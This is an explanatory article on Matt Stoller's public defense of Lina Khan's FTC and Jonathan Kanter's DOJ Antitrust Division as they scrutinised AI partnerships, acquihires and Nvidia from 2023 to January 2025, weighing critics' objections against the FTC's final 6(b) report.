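# Matt Stoller's defense of Lina Khan's and Jonathan Kanter's antitrust enforcement on AI

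## Before 2024: Stoller, the two agencies and the case for acting early on AI

Matt Stoller is an American writer on monopoly and the research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that favors more aggressive antitrust enforcement. During Joe Biden's presidency, he publicly defended the two officials in charge of that enforcement: Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department (DOJ). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Khan and Kanter began warning that the companies already dominating the internet might take control of artificial intelligence too. Their critics replied that the agencies kept losing in court and should leave such a young market alone.

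### Stoller and his organization

Stoller worked on financial policy in the House, including the Federal Reserve and the foreclosure crisis, and later advised the Senate Budget Committee, according to his early biography on BIG, his newsletter. In 2016 he joined Open Markets, an antimonopoly group then inside the think tank New America. In 2017, soon after the group praised a European fine against Google, New America asked it to leave. Stoller and several colleagues set up the American Economic Liberties Project in 2020. His book *Goliath* (2019) is a history of American fights over monopoly, from Louis Brandeis's arrival on the Supreme Court in 1916, through the New Deal, to the economists who later persuaded Washington to give up most antitrust enforcement. He started BIG to promote the book, and by 2023 the newsletter had about 85,000 subscribers.

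Stoller backs antitrust enforcers of either party. In Hot Air's *The Republican lawmaker rattling Silicon Valley* (2019), a repost of a news story, he called Republican senator Josh Hawley's anti-tech leadership "unbelievable," meaning it as praise. He lost some friends on the left as a result. Techdirt's *One More Time With Feeling* (2023) called Hawley's interest in antitrust a pose that Stoller had fallen for, and recalled that after the Capitol riot a software engineer built a website to ask why Stoller had gone quiet about the senator. Stoller still looked for conservative allies. Roll Call's *From the left and the right* (2024) described him deep in conversation with one of them, the writer Oren Cass, about the tax policies behind Shays' Rebellion. He also gave Trump some credit for the years before Khan. In a BIG passage that mjd.id.au's *Biden FTC takes on the Bigs* (2023) reprinted,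 he wrote that antitrust had been "mostly dead" before Biden, though it "had picked up a bit under Trump," and that the FTC had used its authority on the powerless, including church organists.

Stoller's organization, the American Economic Liberties Project, was close to Khan's FTC. Its founder and first executive director, Sarah Miller, left in March 2023 to become a special advisor to Khan, according to the group's *Economic Liberties Executive Director to Depart for Role at FTC* (2023). From that spring on, Stoller was praising an agency where his organization's founder worked. Miller became the FTC's chief of staff and later returned to the group's board, according to its *Economic Liberties Welcomes Founder Sarah Miller* (2025). Alvaro Bedoya, one of Khan's fellow commissioners, also joined the group after leaving the FTC, PYMNTS reported.

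The American Economic Liberties Project also defended Khan in statements that were its own rather than Stoller's. When the Republican commissioner Christine Wilson resigned in February 2023 with an attack on Khan in the Wall Street Journal, Katherine Van Dyck, a lawyer at the organization, replied in *Under Chair Khan, the FTC Is Reinstating the Rule of Law* (2023). The group also kept a running count of the Journal's opinion pieces and letters against Khan, which had reached 75 by late July 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups.

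### What the agencies can and cannot do

The FTC and the Antitrust Division both enforce American antitrust law. The Antitrust Division sues companies in federal court and can bring criminal charges, for instance over price fixing. The FTC cannot bring criminal charges, but it also enforces consumer protection law, and it can try a case before its own administrative judge, subject to appeal in the federal courts. The Senate confirmed Khan in June 2021 by 69 votes to 28, and Kanter that November by 68 to 29.

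Their strongest tool is a monopolization suit under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Because size alone is legal, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by selling something better. If the government wins, a judge can order anything from an end to certain contracts to a breakup. These suits take years. The DOJ sued Google over internet search in 2020, and the trial opened in September 2023.

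Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify both agencies of large acquisitions before they close and then wait, usually 30 days, a process known as premerger review. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but to stop a deal they normally have to persuade a judge. The requirement covers only purchases of shares, assets or control, so a cloud company that gives a startup money and computing power on other terms may not have to file, although the agencies can still investigate the arrangement afterward.

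Since both agencies could investigate the same company, they decide between themselves which one will. This process, called clearance, doesn't require anyone outside the government to do anything.

The FTC also has a tool that the DOJ lacks, the Section 6(b) inquiry, a study in which it can legally require companies to hand over information without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC usually publishes a report at the end. To undo a contract or change how a company behaves, it would have to open a separate case. Khan opened a 6(b) inquiry into AI in January 2024.

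Two schools disagree about what antitrust is for. Stoller, Khan and Kanter belong to the New Brandeis movement, named after Justice Brandeis, which treats concentrated private power as a harm beyond its effect on prices. It opposes the consumer welfare standard, which Robert Bork set out in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Under that standard, a merger or business practice that neither raises prices nor restricts output probably reflects efficiency and should be legal. Khan became known as a law student for a 2017 article in which she argued that this test misses a company like Amazon, which can keep prices low while it takes over the channels its rivals depend on. Critics of the movement say that it protects inefficient producers. Because the two schools weigh prices differently, they soon disagree about a product like ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free in 2023.

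### The warnings of spring 2023

Khan and Kanter both raised concerns about competition in AI at their agencies' joint Enforcers Summit in March 2023, as Robertson reported in *The US government is gearing up for an AI antitrust fight*. Khan worried that machine learning needs huge amounts of data and storage, which the biggest companies already have, and that those companies might "start to panic" at an upset in the industry and turn to anticompetitive tactics. Kanter said that AI depends on scale, and that markets of that kind "often present a greater risk of having deep moats and barriers to entry."

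Khan (2023) made the fuller argument on May 3 in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, a New York Times essay that began with the internet companies of the mid-2000s. She wrote that Facebook and Google had launched services people loved, then built businesses on surveillance while buying or locking out the companies that threatened them. In her view, policy choices had shaped this outcome, and it was not inevitable. She did not say which officials should have done what, or when, but she drew a lesson about timing. She called AI "another moment of choice" and said officials had a duty not to repeat the history.

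Khan wrote that a handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and large stores of data that every AI startup needs. Such a company, she argued, could refuse these inputs to competing startups or offer them on worse terms, and so decide which companies succeed in markets it does not yet dominate. She also warned that companies could use AI pricing tools to collude, and that the technology could greatly increase fraud and automate discrimination in jobs and housing. She did not ask for a new statute, because she believed the FTC already had the jurisdiction it needed.

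The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* said it found neither the regulatory issue nor the "here's how" part in Khan's essay. That criticism is half fair. Khan did explain how to regulate AI, by enforcing existing laws, but her competition claims were nearly all about what dominant companies *could* do, and she accused no AI company of having done it. When the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page investigative letter that summer, mostly about consumer protection, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence* linked the letter to the essay and described the agency as trying to insert itself everywhere.

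Khan drew her evidence that early action works from two older cases. IBM, under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, began to sell its software separately from its machines, and an independent software industry grew up. AT&T had to open its patents to others. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, took the AT&T example to mean the company's breakup after a 1982 settlement, and cited a study in which telecommunications patenting rose 19% between 1981 and 1990. Khan's phrase about a "patent vault" better fits a 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its existing patents. IBM is the more revealing precedent. The government dropped its suit against the company after 13 years and nearly 1,000 witnesses. If the suit did any good, it was by making IBM cautious. Much of the later defense of Khan and Kanter, including Stoller's, rests on that kind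 of effect, which is real in some cases but very hard to measure.

By the autumn, others in the antimonopoly camp were calling for early action. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), two law professors who thank Stoller among others for his suggestions, urged policymakers to apply antimonopoly tools to AI early in the technology's development. Their proposals went well beyond lawsuits to include utility-style regulation, industrial policy and publicly owned alternatives. Stoller's former colleagues at the Open Markets Institute wrote more bluntly in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) that a handful of giants had "already positioned themselves to control the future" of AI.

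### Stoller and Sharda on the Google trial

That September, Stoller set out his own view of AI in *The Google Search Trial*, a paper he wrote with Sahaj Sharda. The Trump administration had filed the suit against Google, and Kanter's division was about to take it to trial before Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had broken the law. Stoller and Sharda wrote that the ruling could determine how generative AI developed as well as who controlled search. If Mehta sided with Google, they said, he might become "a butcher of the would-be entrants."

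Stoller and Sharda started from the premise that a new technology does not end a monopoly by itself. Many analysts in early 2023 thought ChatGPT would break Google's dominance of search, which no court had done. Stoller and Sharda pointed to Bing, which Microsoft had relaunched with OpenAI's technology. After a brief rise, its share of search was back at 3%, where it had been before the launch. They argued that the reason was distribution, because a better product could not reach people who never encountered it. According to the DOJ's complaint, Google's exclusionary contracts with phone makers, carriers and browsers covered just under 60% of American search queries, and Google's own properties, such as its Chrome browser, brought the total to roughly 80%.

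Stoller and Sharda use Neeva as their example. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, founded it as an ad-free subscription search engine with its own web index and generative AI model. Users who switched tended to stay, but few people changed their default settings to use it, and Neeva closed in the spring of 2023. Stoller and Sharda think Neeva would likely have broken into the market if the law had barred Google's tactics. They may be right, but they do not consider how many people the subscription put off when Google was free.

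They also draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow to explain why a monopolist might hold back an invention. A newcomer earns the full value of an invention, while a monopolist earns only the difference between the new profits and the old ones it would give up, so it has less reason to develop the invention and may have reason to fear it. In 1934 an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs had a working answering machine in his office. AT&T suppressed it because executives believed people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them. In their account, Google did something similar. It bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and controlled most of the relevant technology, but used it mainly to strengthen its advertising business until the much smaller OpenAI released a product the public could use.

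Stoller and Sharda argue that the law opens such markets to competition. They cite Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, and Microsoft is the best example because Google benefited. Microsoft employees had talked informally about redirecting anyone who typed "Google" into the company's browser to Microsoft's own search page. One insider recalled that they dropped the idea because, after the government's lawsuit, nobody wanted to get into trouble again. Stoller and Sharda contrast this with the FTC's decision, a decade before their paper, to drop an investigation of Google just as people were moving from desktop computers to phones. They write that this time a judge could help rivals by requiring Google to share data or make its products work with theirs, ending the exclusive contracts, or splitting the company.

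OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the most disruptive product in years, with Microsoft's money and without needing a court order, which is awkward for Stoller and Sharda's argument. They warned that Google and Microsoft were "already trying to lock up necessary inputs" for AI search, but they did not examine Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the kind of deal the FTC would soon focus on. They wrote that "no one can know" whether chatbots would replace search engines or merely add to them. Kanter had stressed how much AI depends on scale, but they argued that in search the gains from more data tail off, so a rival needs enough queries but not as many as Google has. They offered no such estimate for AI models, where the answer might be different.

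The paper has much in common with Khan's essay, including the examples of IBM and AT&T, but Stoller and Sharda don't mention the essay or name Khan or Kanter. They were defending a lawsuit and a theory of how antitrust helps new technology, and did not discuss the two enforcers' handling of AI companies.

### The argument over wins and losses

In 2023, Stoller defended the enforcers' general record. The FTC had failed to stop Meta from buying Within, a maker of virtual reality fitness apps, early that year, and Microsoft from buying the game company Activision Blizzard that summer. Much of the press concluded that Biden's antitrust revival had flopped. When Will Norris put this to Stoller for an October article in Washington Monthly, he replied, "That's a complete bullshit narrative." Without mentioning AI, he said the enforcers had been "successful at deterring mergers, winning cases, and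 changing some aspects of the law."

Washington Monthly offered figures as evidence of deterrence. Merger filings fell by roughly 40% in the year after Biden's team took over, and the total value of completed mergers in 2023 was running 40% below the average of the previous five years. Norris conceded that other factors may have contributed, and they surely did, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which makes acquisitions more expensive whoever runs the FTC. Individual deals are better evidence. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm after the FTC sued. In December 2023, Stoller counted four major deals that had collapsed within two weeks of one another after challenges (*Anti Trust Hurdles Awaiting WarnerMount*). The Mercatus Center's *Antitrust Enforcement in 2023*, a skeptical review, questioned whether Khan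 should count abandoned deals as victories.

Stoller's claim about "winning cases" is his weakest. The DOJ had blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster in 2022, on the novel ground that authors would earn less, and in May 2023 it broke up a partnership between JetBlue and American Airlines. But the Mercatus Center found that the Penguin case was the DOJ's only notable win in a merger trial in 2022. Stoller himself had written in *The Antitrust Shooting War Has Started* of "stinging losses" when the DOJ failed to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare and the FTC lost a similar case. He blamed Trump-appointed judges and "pro-monopoly government bureaucrats." Others in the movement thought it was silly to keep score. The LPE Project's *Taking Stock of the New Antimonopoly Movement* compared it to fans arguing over which college football team deserves a playoff place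 when the teams have never faced the same opponents.

Observers did not always agree on who had won a case. In December 2023 an appeals court ruled on the merger of the gene-sequencing company Illumina with Grail, a maker of cancer tests. MLex's *Even in defeat, FTC, DOJ advance important US case law in 2023* treated the ruling as a major FTC win because the judges agreed that the agency had shown likely harm to competition. The Mercatus Center stressed that the same judges threw out the FTC's order to undo the merger because the agency had applied the wrong legal standard to the companies' rebuttal. Both accounts of the ruling are accurate. Illumina then chose to sell Grail anyway.

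Stoller's modest third claim, that the enforcers had changed "some aspects" of the law, was better supported. The judge in the Within case ruled against the FTC on the facts but accepted its legal theories, as the law firm Arnold & Porter told its corporate clients in *Antitrust Agency Insights First Quarter 2023* (2023). The firm expected the agency to bring more such cases in young markets. The agencies' draft merger guidelines of July 2023 were a weaker kind of change, because judges often defer to such guidelines but do not have to. The Within ruling was the part of the 2023 record most directly relevant to AI. It supported the idea that a giant can break the law by buying a small company in a market it has not yet entered. It gave less support to cases in which the giant funds a startup and leaves it formally independent, as Microsoft had done with OpenAI.

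## 2024: the inquiry into AI partnerships and the division of investigations

On January 25, 2024, the FTC opened its Section 6(b) inquiry into AI partnerships, deals in which a large cloud company invests in an AI developer without buying it. It sent orders to the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and to three of their investors: Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

The inquiry covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate deals with Anthropic. The FTC described all three as "multi-billion-dollar" investments and gave no total. Nylen (2024), in *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns*, put the total at more than $19 billion, with over $13 billion from Microsoft, up to $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

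Many of the FTC's questions concerned who influenced whom. It asked for the agreements, the strategic reasons for them, and details of how the companies decided on new products, what oversight rights the investors had, and what the two sides discussed at their regular meetings. It also asked about market shares, expected sales growth, competition for the inputs that AI developers need, and anything the companies had told foreign governments. The companies had 45 days to answer. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders, though all three were Democrats and the two Republican seats were empty.

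Khan told a workshop that day that the FTC was examining whether the ties let dominant companies "exert undue influence or gain privileged access," as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter more bluntly accused the investors of structuring their deals to avoid notifying the agencies, and warned that studying a market was no substitute for enforcing the law in it. Her warning was fair, since such studies can take years. In January 2024 the FTC was still finishing two it had begun in 2021 and 2022. However, the FTC could use what it learned from a study to open a formal investigation.

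### Stoller's statement and the OpenAI deal

Stoller responded the same day with a three-sentence statement, published in full in the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024). O'Brien quoted part of it in the Associated Press story. Stoller was glad that the FTC and the European Union were examining what he called "big quasi-mergers with AI firms." He said big technology companies knew they could not buy the top AI companies, so they were "finding ways of exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition." He added, "Enforcers need to step in, and they are."

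He offered no evidence, but the Microsoft deal supports his claim about influence. Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that the investment came partly as computing power, which OpenAI used to train its models in Microsoft's data centers. A startup funded this way depends on its investor for computing power as well as money. It could reduce that dependence by renting from another cloud company, but Microsoft's contracts kept OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals, according to The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*.

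Microsoft also received exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI built, O'Brien reported, and over the following years it added OpenAI's technology to nearly all its products. This gave Microsoft the main commercial benefit of owning an AI laboratory without having to own one. Accounts differ on what it received for its $13 billion. Nover, in *Antitrust regulators zero in on AI*, wrote that Microsoft had bought no equity and would take half of OpenAI's revenues until it had recovered the money. The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI face potential US antitrust probes* said the money was for what would be a 49% stake in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary.

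Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI even before it had a seat on the board. When OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the roughly 700 employees who were threatening to leave and lobbied for Altman's return. Within days he was back and most of the old board had resigned. Microsoft then got a nonvoting board seat. In Davos in January 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We definitely don't have control."

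Stoller may have been right in law. Microsoft told Britain's competition regulator that it had been able to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025). That admission closely matches Stoller's description. But the regulator was assessing whether Microsoft's control had increased, and on that basis it decided in March 2025 that the partnership was not a merger. The European Commission, whose scrutiny Stoller had welcomed, had concluded by mid-2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

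American law might reach further. The Clayton Act, the main merger statute, covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and "assets" can be read broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) cited a deal that counted as an acquisition in which a company received exclusive rights to distribute a television series, plus a 27.5% commission. By that reasoning, an exclusive license to an AI model could also count. *Control Capture and Competition* (2026), a law review essay, still finds a gap in merger law where one company controls another through contracts. It proposes that such control should trigger merger review when it is evident in anticompetitive results.

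None of the three partnerships went through premerger review when the companies made them. Microsoft said it did not report its investment because it had not gained control of OpenAI, and Nylen added that the reporting rules did not cover acquisitions of nonprofits like OpenAI, whatever their value. Amazon and Google had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, loans that turn into shares at the startup's next funding round, so the two companies had nothing to report until then.

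### Albrecht's objection

It is harder to show that the investors chose partnerships because they could not buy the companies. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI two years before Khan took office. A nonprofit board also controlled OpenAI, which would have complicated a takeover under any FTC chair. Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, told Nover that over three decades investments in AI had occurred at about three times the rate of acquisitions. She has also found that for much of that time the government rarely challenged digital mergers. Her figures suggest that investing in AI companies was common long before the enforcers made buying them risky.

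Brian Albrecht, the chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, did see a connection. He told Nover that any big technology company now had to worry about the FTC whenever it made a major investment or business decision, and "that makes investments relatively more attractive than acquisitions." He thought partnerships should get more leniency than mergers, though not immunity. In his view, Khan wanted to bring "any tech case, instead of good cases," and the inquiry seemed to reflect an attitude of "we need to do something, and this is something."

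Albrecht, who was criticizing the enforcers, gave much the same account of the companies' motives as Stoller, who was praising them. This is a problem for Stoller's broader defense, because in 2023 he had counted the deterrence of mergers among the enforcers' successes. If fear of the FTC stopped Microsoft or Google from buying AI startups, it may also have pushed them toward deals that they did not have to report. A defense that credits Khan and Kanter with deterring mergers has to take those deals into account too.

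A defender could reply that the substitutes do less damage. Anthropic took money from both Amazon and Google, which it could hardly have done as a subsidiary of either, and it could still hope to use each as leverage with the other. Scrutiny may also have weakened the ties. Microsoft gave up its seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and Apple dropped its reported plans to get one. Meyer (2024), in *Big AI's 'reverse acqui-hire' deals get more scrutiny*, called the regulators' attention "a clear culprit." But Microsoft had saved Altman's job before it had a board seat, and it lost little by giving the seat up while it kept the computing contracts, the license and its share of the revenue.

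The better defense would be that the enforcers could police partnerships too. Sander McComiskey (2024) made that case for the Open Markets Institute in *The Corner Newsletter*, writing that antitrust law had always let the agencies examine licensing deals and minority investments, but that in recent years they had looked almost entirely at formal mergers. That defense would work only if the agencies brought a case, and they first had to agree on which of them would investigate.

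### The June agreement

When Stoller said in January that enforcers were stepping in, the FTC and the DOJ both wanted to investigate Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and neither would give way. Each had a reasonable claim because the DOJ had generally handled Microsoft since it sued the company over Windows in the 1990s, and the FTC had just fought Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. According to the ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*, the stalemate limited the government's ability to respond to a fast-changing industry.

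The agencies agreed in early June on how to divide the investigations. The DOJ took the lead on Nvidia, although the FTC had sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *S clears way for antitrust inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Khan as saying in February that the FTC was trying to find "potential problems at the inception rather than years and years and years later." Arguing over jurisdiction for four months or more worked against that aim.

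The DOJ and FTC had made a similar agreement in 2019, after which the DOJ sued Google and Apple, and the FTC sued Meta and Amazon. Those lawsuits took time, with the DOJ suing Google in 2020 and Apple only in March 2024. The agreement on AI left Khan and Kanter a little over seven months before the next president took office. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft only in the last days of the Biden administration, and that FTC staff were still pursuing it under Trump.

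Kanter told the Financial Times that he was looking at "monopoly choke points and the competitive landscape" in AI and meant to do so urgently, Il Sole 24 Ore's *US, Antitrust* reported. A choke point is a stage of production that rivals cannot get around. According to PYMNTS's account of the interview, his examination covered computing power, training data, cloud services and engineering talent. Khan's 2023 essay had covered all of these except talent, which was a timely addition because Microsoft had just hired most of a startup's staff.

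There is no known comment by Stoller on the June agreement, nor any from 2024 on the investigations of Inflection and Nvidia. His January statement was about partnerships with AI companies, so it is weak evidence of his views on a hiring deal or a chipmaker.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI made a consumer chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder and chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, along with its chief scientist and an estimated 70 other employees, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft also paid roughly $650 million for access to Inflection's models and for legal protections, but formally it bought none of the startup's assets, as *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains. Inflection stayed in business under new managers and switched from serving consumers to serving corporate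 clients. This kind of deal, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company, is called a reverse acquihire.

The FTC began investigating whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid premerger review. The price was more than five times the $119.5 million at which companies had to report an acquisition that year, so the case depended on whether Microsoft had acquired shares or assets. Microsoft had bought no shares, and employees don't count as assets under the reporting rules because they can quit. An exclusive license might have counted, like the television rights, but PYMNTS described the licenses in this and two similar deals as non-exclusive. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* points out that reverse acquihires attract large companies partly because they can fall outside these rules.

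Microsoft had a good case on the wording of the law. A spokesperson said the agreements had let Microsoft recruit people who could speed up work on Copilot, its AI assistant, and that it was confident it had met its reporting obligations. But the premerger rules require the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid filing and to judge the deal by its substance. The FTC would have had to show that Microsoft chose to hire and license to escape review, rather than simply because it wanted the team and had no use for the rest of the company.

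In substance, the deal looked much like a takeover. Microsoft had Inflection's founders, most of its staff and the use of its models, and Inflection had moved away from its main product. Inflection's new chief operating officer insisted that it was "a wholly independent company." Siegler, a technology writer, compared it to a firm whose only employee answers the phone in a warehouse full of empty desks.

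Even if the FTC had proved evasion, it would have shown only that Microsoft should have filed. To undo the deal under the Clayton Act, the agency would have had to define a market, show probable harm to competition and prove that the deal caused it, which PYMNTS considered difficult in a field changing so fast. That September, British officials decided that the hiring amounted to a merger, considered whether it would harm competition, and cleared it.

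The American investigation did not deter similar deals either. The press reported it in early June, and by the end of August Amazon had made such a deal with the startup Adept and Google had made one with Character. All three startups moved away from developing their own large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while the companies that had hired their engineers kept building them. PYMNTS raised the possibility that the larger companies had sidelined the startups deliberately. The startups may also have been unable to afford to keep competing. In either case, this is poor evidence for the deterrence that Stoller credited to the enforcers, at least for deals short of a purchase.

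### Nvidia

The DOJ's investigation of Nvidia concerned a different legal question, monopolization. Nvidia sold the great majority of the chips that companies used to train and run AI models. To bring a case, the DOJ also needed evidence that Nvidia had shut out rivals.

By early August, the DOJ was looking into competitors' complaints about Nvidia's conduct, according to Fortune (2024). One concern was CUDA, the Nvidia software that programmers use to run AI systems on its chips. A developer who has written years of code for CUDA can't easily move to another company's hardware. According to *U.S. to Probe AI Monopoly Concerns*, French authorities had also raised claims that Nvidia favored some cloud companies over others. The American Action Forum's *The DOJ and Nvidia* added suspicions that Nvidia was tying its chips to its other AI products and that its purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software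 for managing AI computing, would harm competition.

On September 3, *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* (King and Nylen, 2024) reported that the DOJ had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies, after earlier sending them questionnaires. This looked like an escalation because subpoenas, unlike questionnaires, legally oblige a company to answer. Nvidia's shares lost nearly $280 billion in value that day. The next day, Nvidia said it had been in contact with the DOJ but had received no subpoena (Moretti, 2024, *Nvidia says it didn’t get a DOJ subpoena*). The two accounts may be compatible, because in civil antitrust cases the DOJ usually uses a civil investigative demand, which lawyers and reporters often loosely call a subpoena.

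Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and longtime supporter of tougher antitrust enforcement, backed the investigation that week. She argued that only American regulators could restore competition in the industry, and cited a fall of about 80% in the number of US venture deals for AI chip startups between 2022 and 2023 (Senator Warren's office, 2024). But investors were cutting back on many kinds of startups as interest rates rose, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of Nvidia's behavior.

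The American Action Forum, which favors lighter regulation, accepted that regulators should look for anticompetitive conduct but thought the Biden administration was too quick to assume that "big is bad." Size alone is not illegal under antitrust law. The suspicions about CUDA and tying were specific enough to investigate, but investigators would need internal documents and customers' testimony to tell whether buyers stayed with Nvidia because they were locked in or because its chips were better. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces increased antitrust pressure as Justice Department sends subpoena requests* (2024) reported that in early September the DOJ was still gathering that evidence and had filed no complaint.

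## January 2025: the final report and Stoller's verdict on the enforcers

On January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration, the FTC published the results of its Section 6(b) inquiry. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) drew on contracts and internal documents that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over through September 2024. The investments had grown since the inquiry began. According to public figures the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

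### What the staff found in the contracts

Much of this money was due to come back to the investors. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested. Press reports said only that OpenAI had promised Microsoft "billions." The staff called this "circular spending" and wrote that it may have limited the investors' potential losses. One cloud company expected to recover its capital spending even if its partner ran out of money, because it could use the computing capacity itself or sell it to someone else.

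At least one of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams. But the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

The investors' formal rights were more modest. Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. The staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of stake Microsoft held, which may be why press accounts differed. At least one investor had a right to advance notice of its partner's important decisions. The staff cautioned that some investors had used their consultation rights more than others.

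Some of the commercial terms were more restrictive. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good as the ones it sold directly. It could not release a new model on its own service first, or attract customers there with a much better one.

The investors also learned a great deal about companies they competed with, since all three cloud companies were building AI models themselves. At least one could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some agreements let engineers from one company work inside the other, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

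These findings support Stoller's 2024 claim that big technology companies were gaining influence over AI developers without buying them. They give less support to his explanation that the companies knew they could not buy the developers. According to the FTC staff, some of the companies recognized that a cloud company might one day acquire its partner, though others were less receptive to the idea. The staff also attributed the resurgence of such deals partly to "increased merger scrutiny." Khan's own agency was thus making a point similar to one the economist Brian Albrecht had made in criticizing the inquiry, though the staff offered little evidence for it.

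One passage points to a possible loss of competition. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer. If the company would otherwise have built its own model, customers may have one fewer model to choose from. But another cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was ready, which would eventually give customers another option.

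### The concerns, the black bars and the dissents

The staff set out their competition concerns in a separate chapter on "areas to watch." A cloud company with a stake in one developer might withhold computing power from that developer's rivals, and the partnerships might also concentrate scarce engineers in a few companies. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and the staff did not establish that a partnership had caused the problem or that the problem had lasted.

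The staff also worried that exclusive contracts and incompatible chips would make it hard for developers to leave. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two announced their partnership in 2019. The staff further warned that the investors could use what they learned from their partners to build competing products.

Nearly every sentence in that chapter contains "could" or "might." The staff did not define a market or find that anyone had broken the law. They wrote that judging the effect on competition was "beyond the scope" of their work because it would require evidence from companies outside the study. The report could not have changed any contract, even if its findings had been firmer.

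The published version is also hard to use as evidence. The FTC blacked out names, figures and whole passages to protect trade secrets, and it often attributed a term to "at least one partnership" without identifying which. One redaction covers a quotation from a company about the possibility of buying its partner.

Khan was less cautious than her staff. In the FTC's press release, she said the report showed how partnerships could trap developers, expose confidential information and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs." The two Republican commissioners supported publication but dissented from the chapter on competition concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions and told readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism." Yet Ferguson,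 whom Trump had chosen to replace Khan as chair, also wanted the FTC to make sure big technology companies did not blunt a competitive threat by controlling AI developers, a concern very close to Stoller's.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the findings deserved policymakers' attention. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might lead to products that restrict free speech, which was quite different from anything Khan had raised.

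The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argued that Khan had spent a year on the subject and found nothing. It compared her to a prosecutor who gets an indictment on the front page and lets the acquittal run at the back. The complaint about publicity has some merit, but the FTC's report did not clear the companies, because the staff never tested whether the deals harmed competition.

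### Stoller's thread

Stoller posted his verdict on the enforcers in a thread on X the same day. He wrote that they had gone "full Tony Montana on big business this week before Trump people took over," a reference to the drug lord in *Scarface* who keeps shooting until he is killed. The historian Richardson (2025) repeated most of his list in her widely read newsletter the next day.

AI was one of about 16 items on Stoller's list. The FTC had sued the tractor maker John Deere over repairs, the landlord Greystar over hidden fees and Pepsi over discounts for Walmart. The DOJ had sued large landlords over rent-fixing and the private equity firm KKR over its merger filings. Stoller also credited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had acted against Capital One and the credit bureaus, and gave the Transportation Department an honorary mention. On AI, he wrote that the FTC had exposed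 the ties among the five companies, leaving "a roadmap" for anyone worried that big technology companies were consolidating the field.

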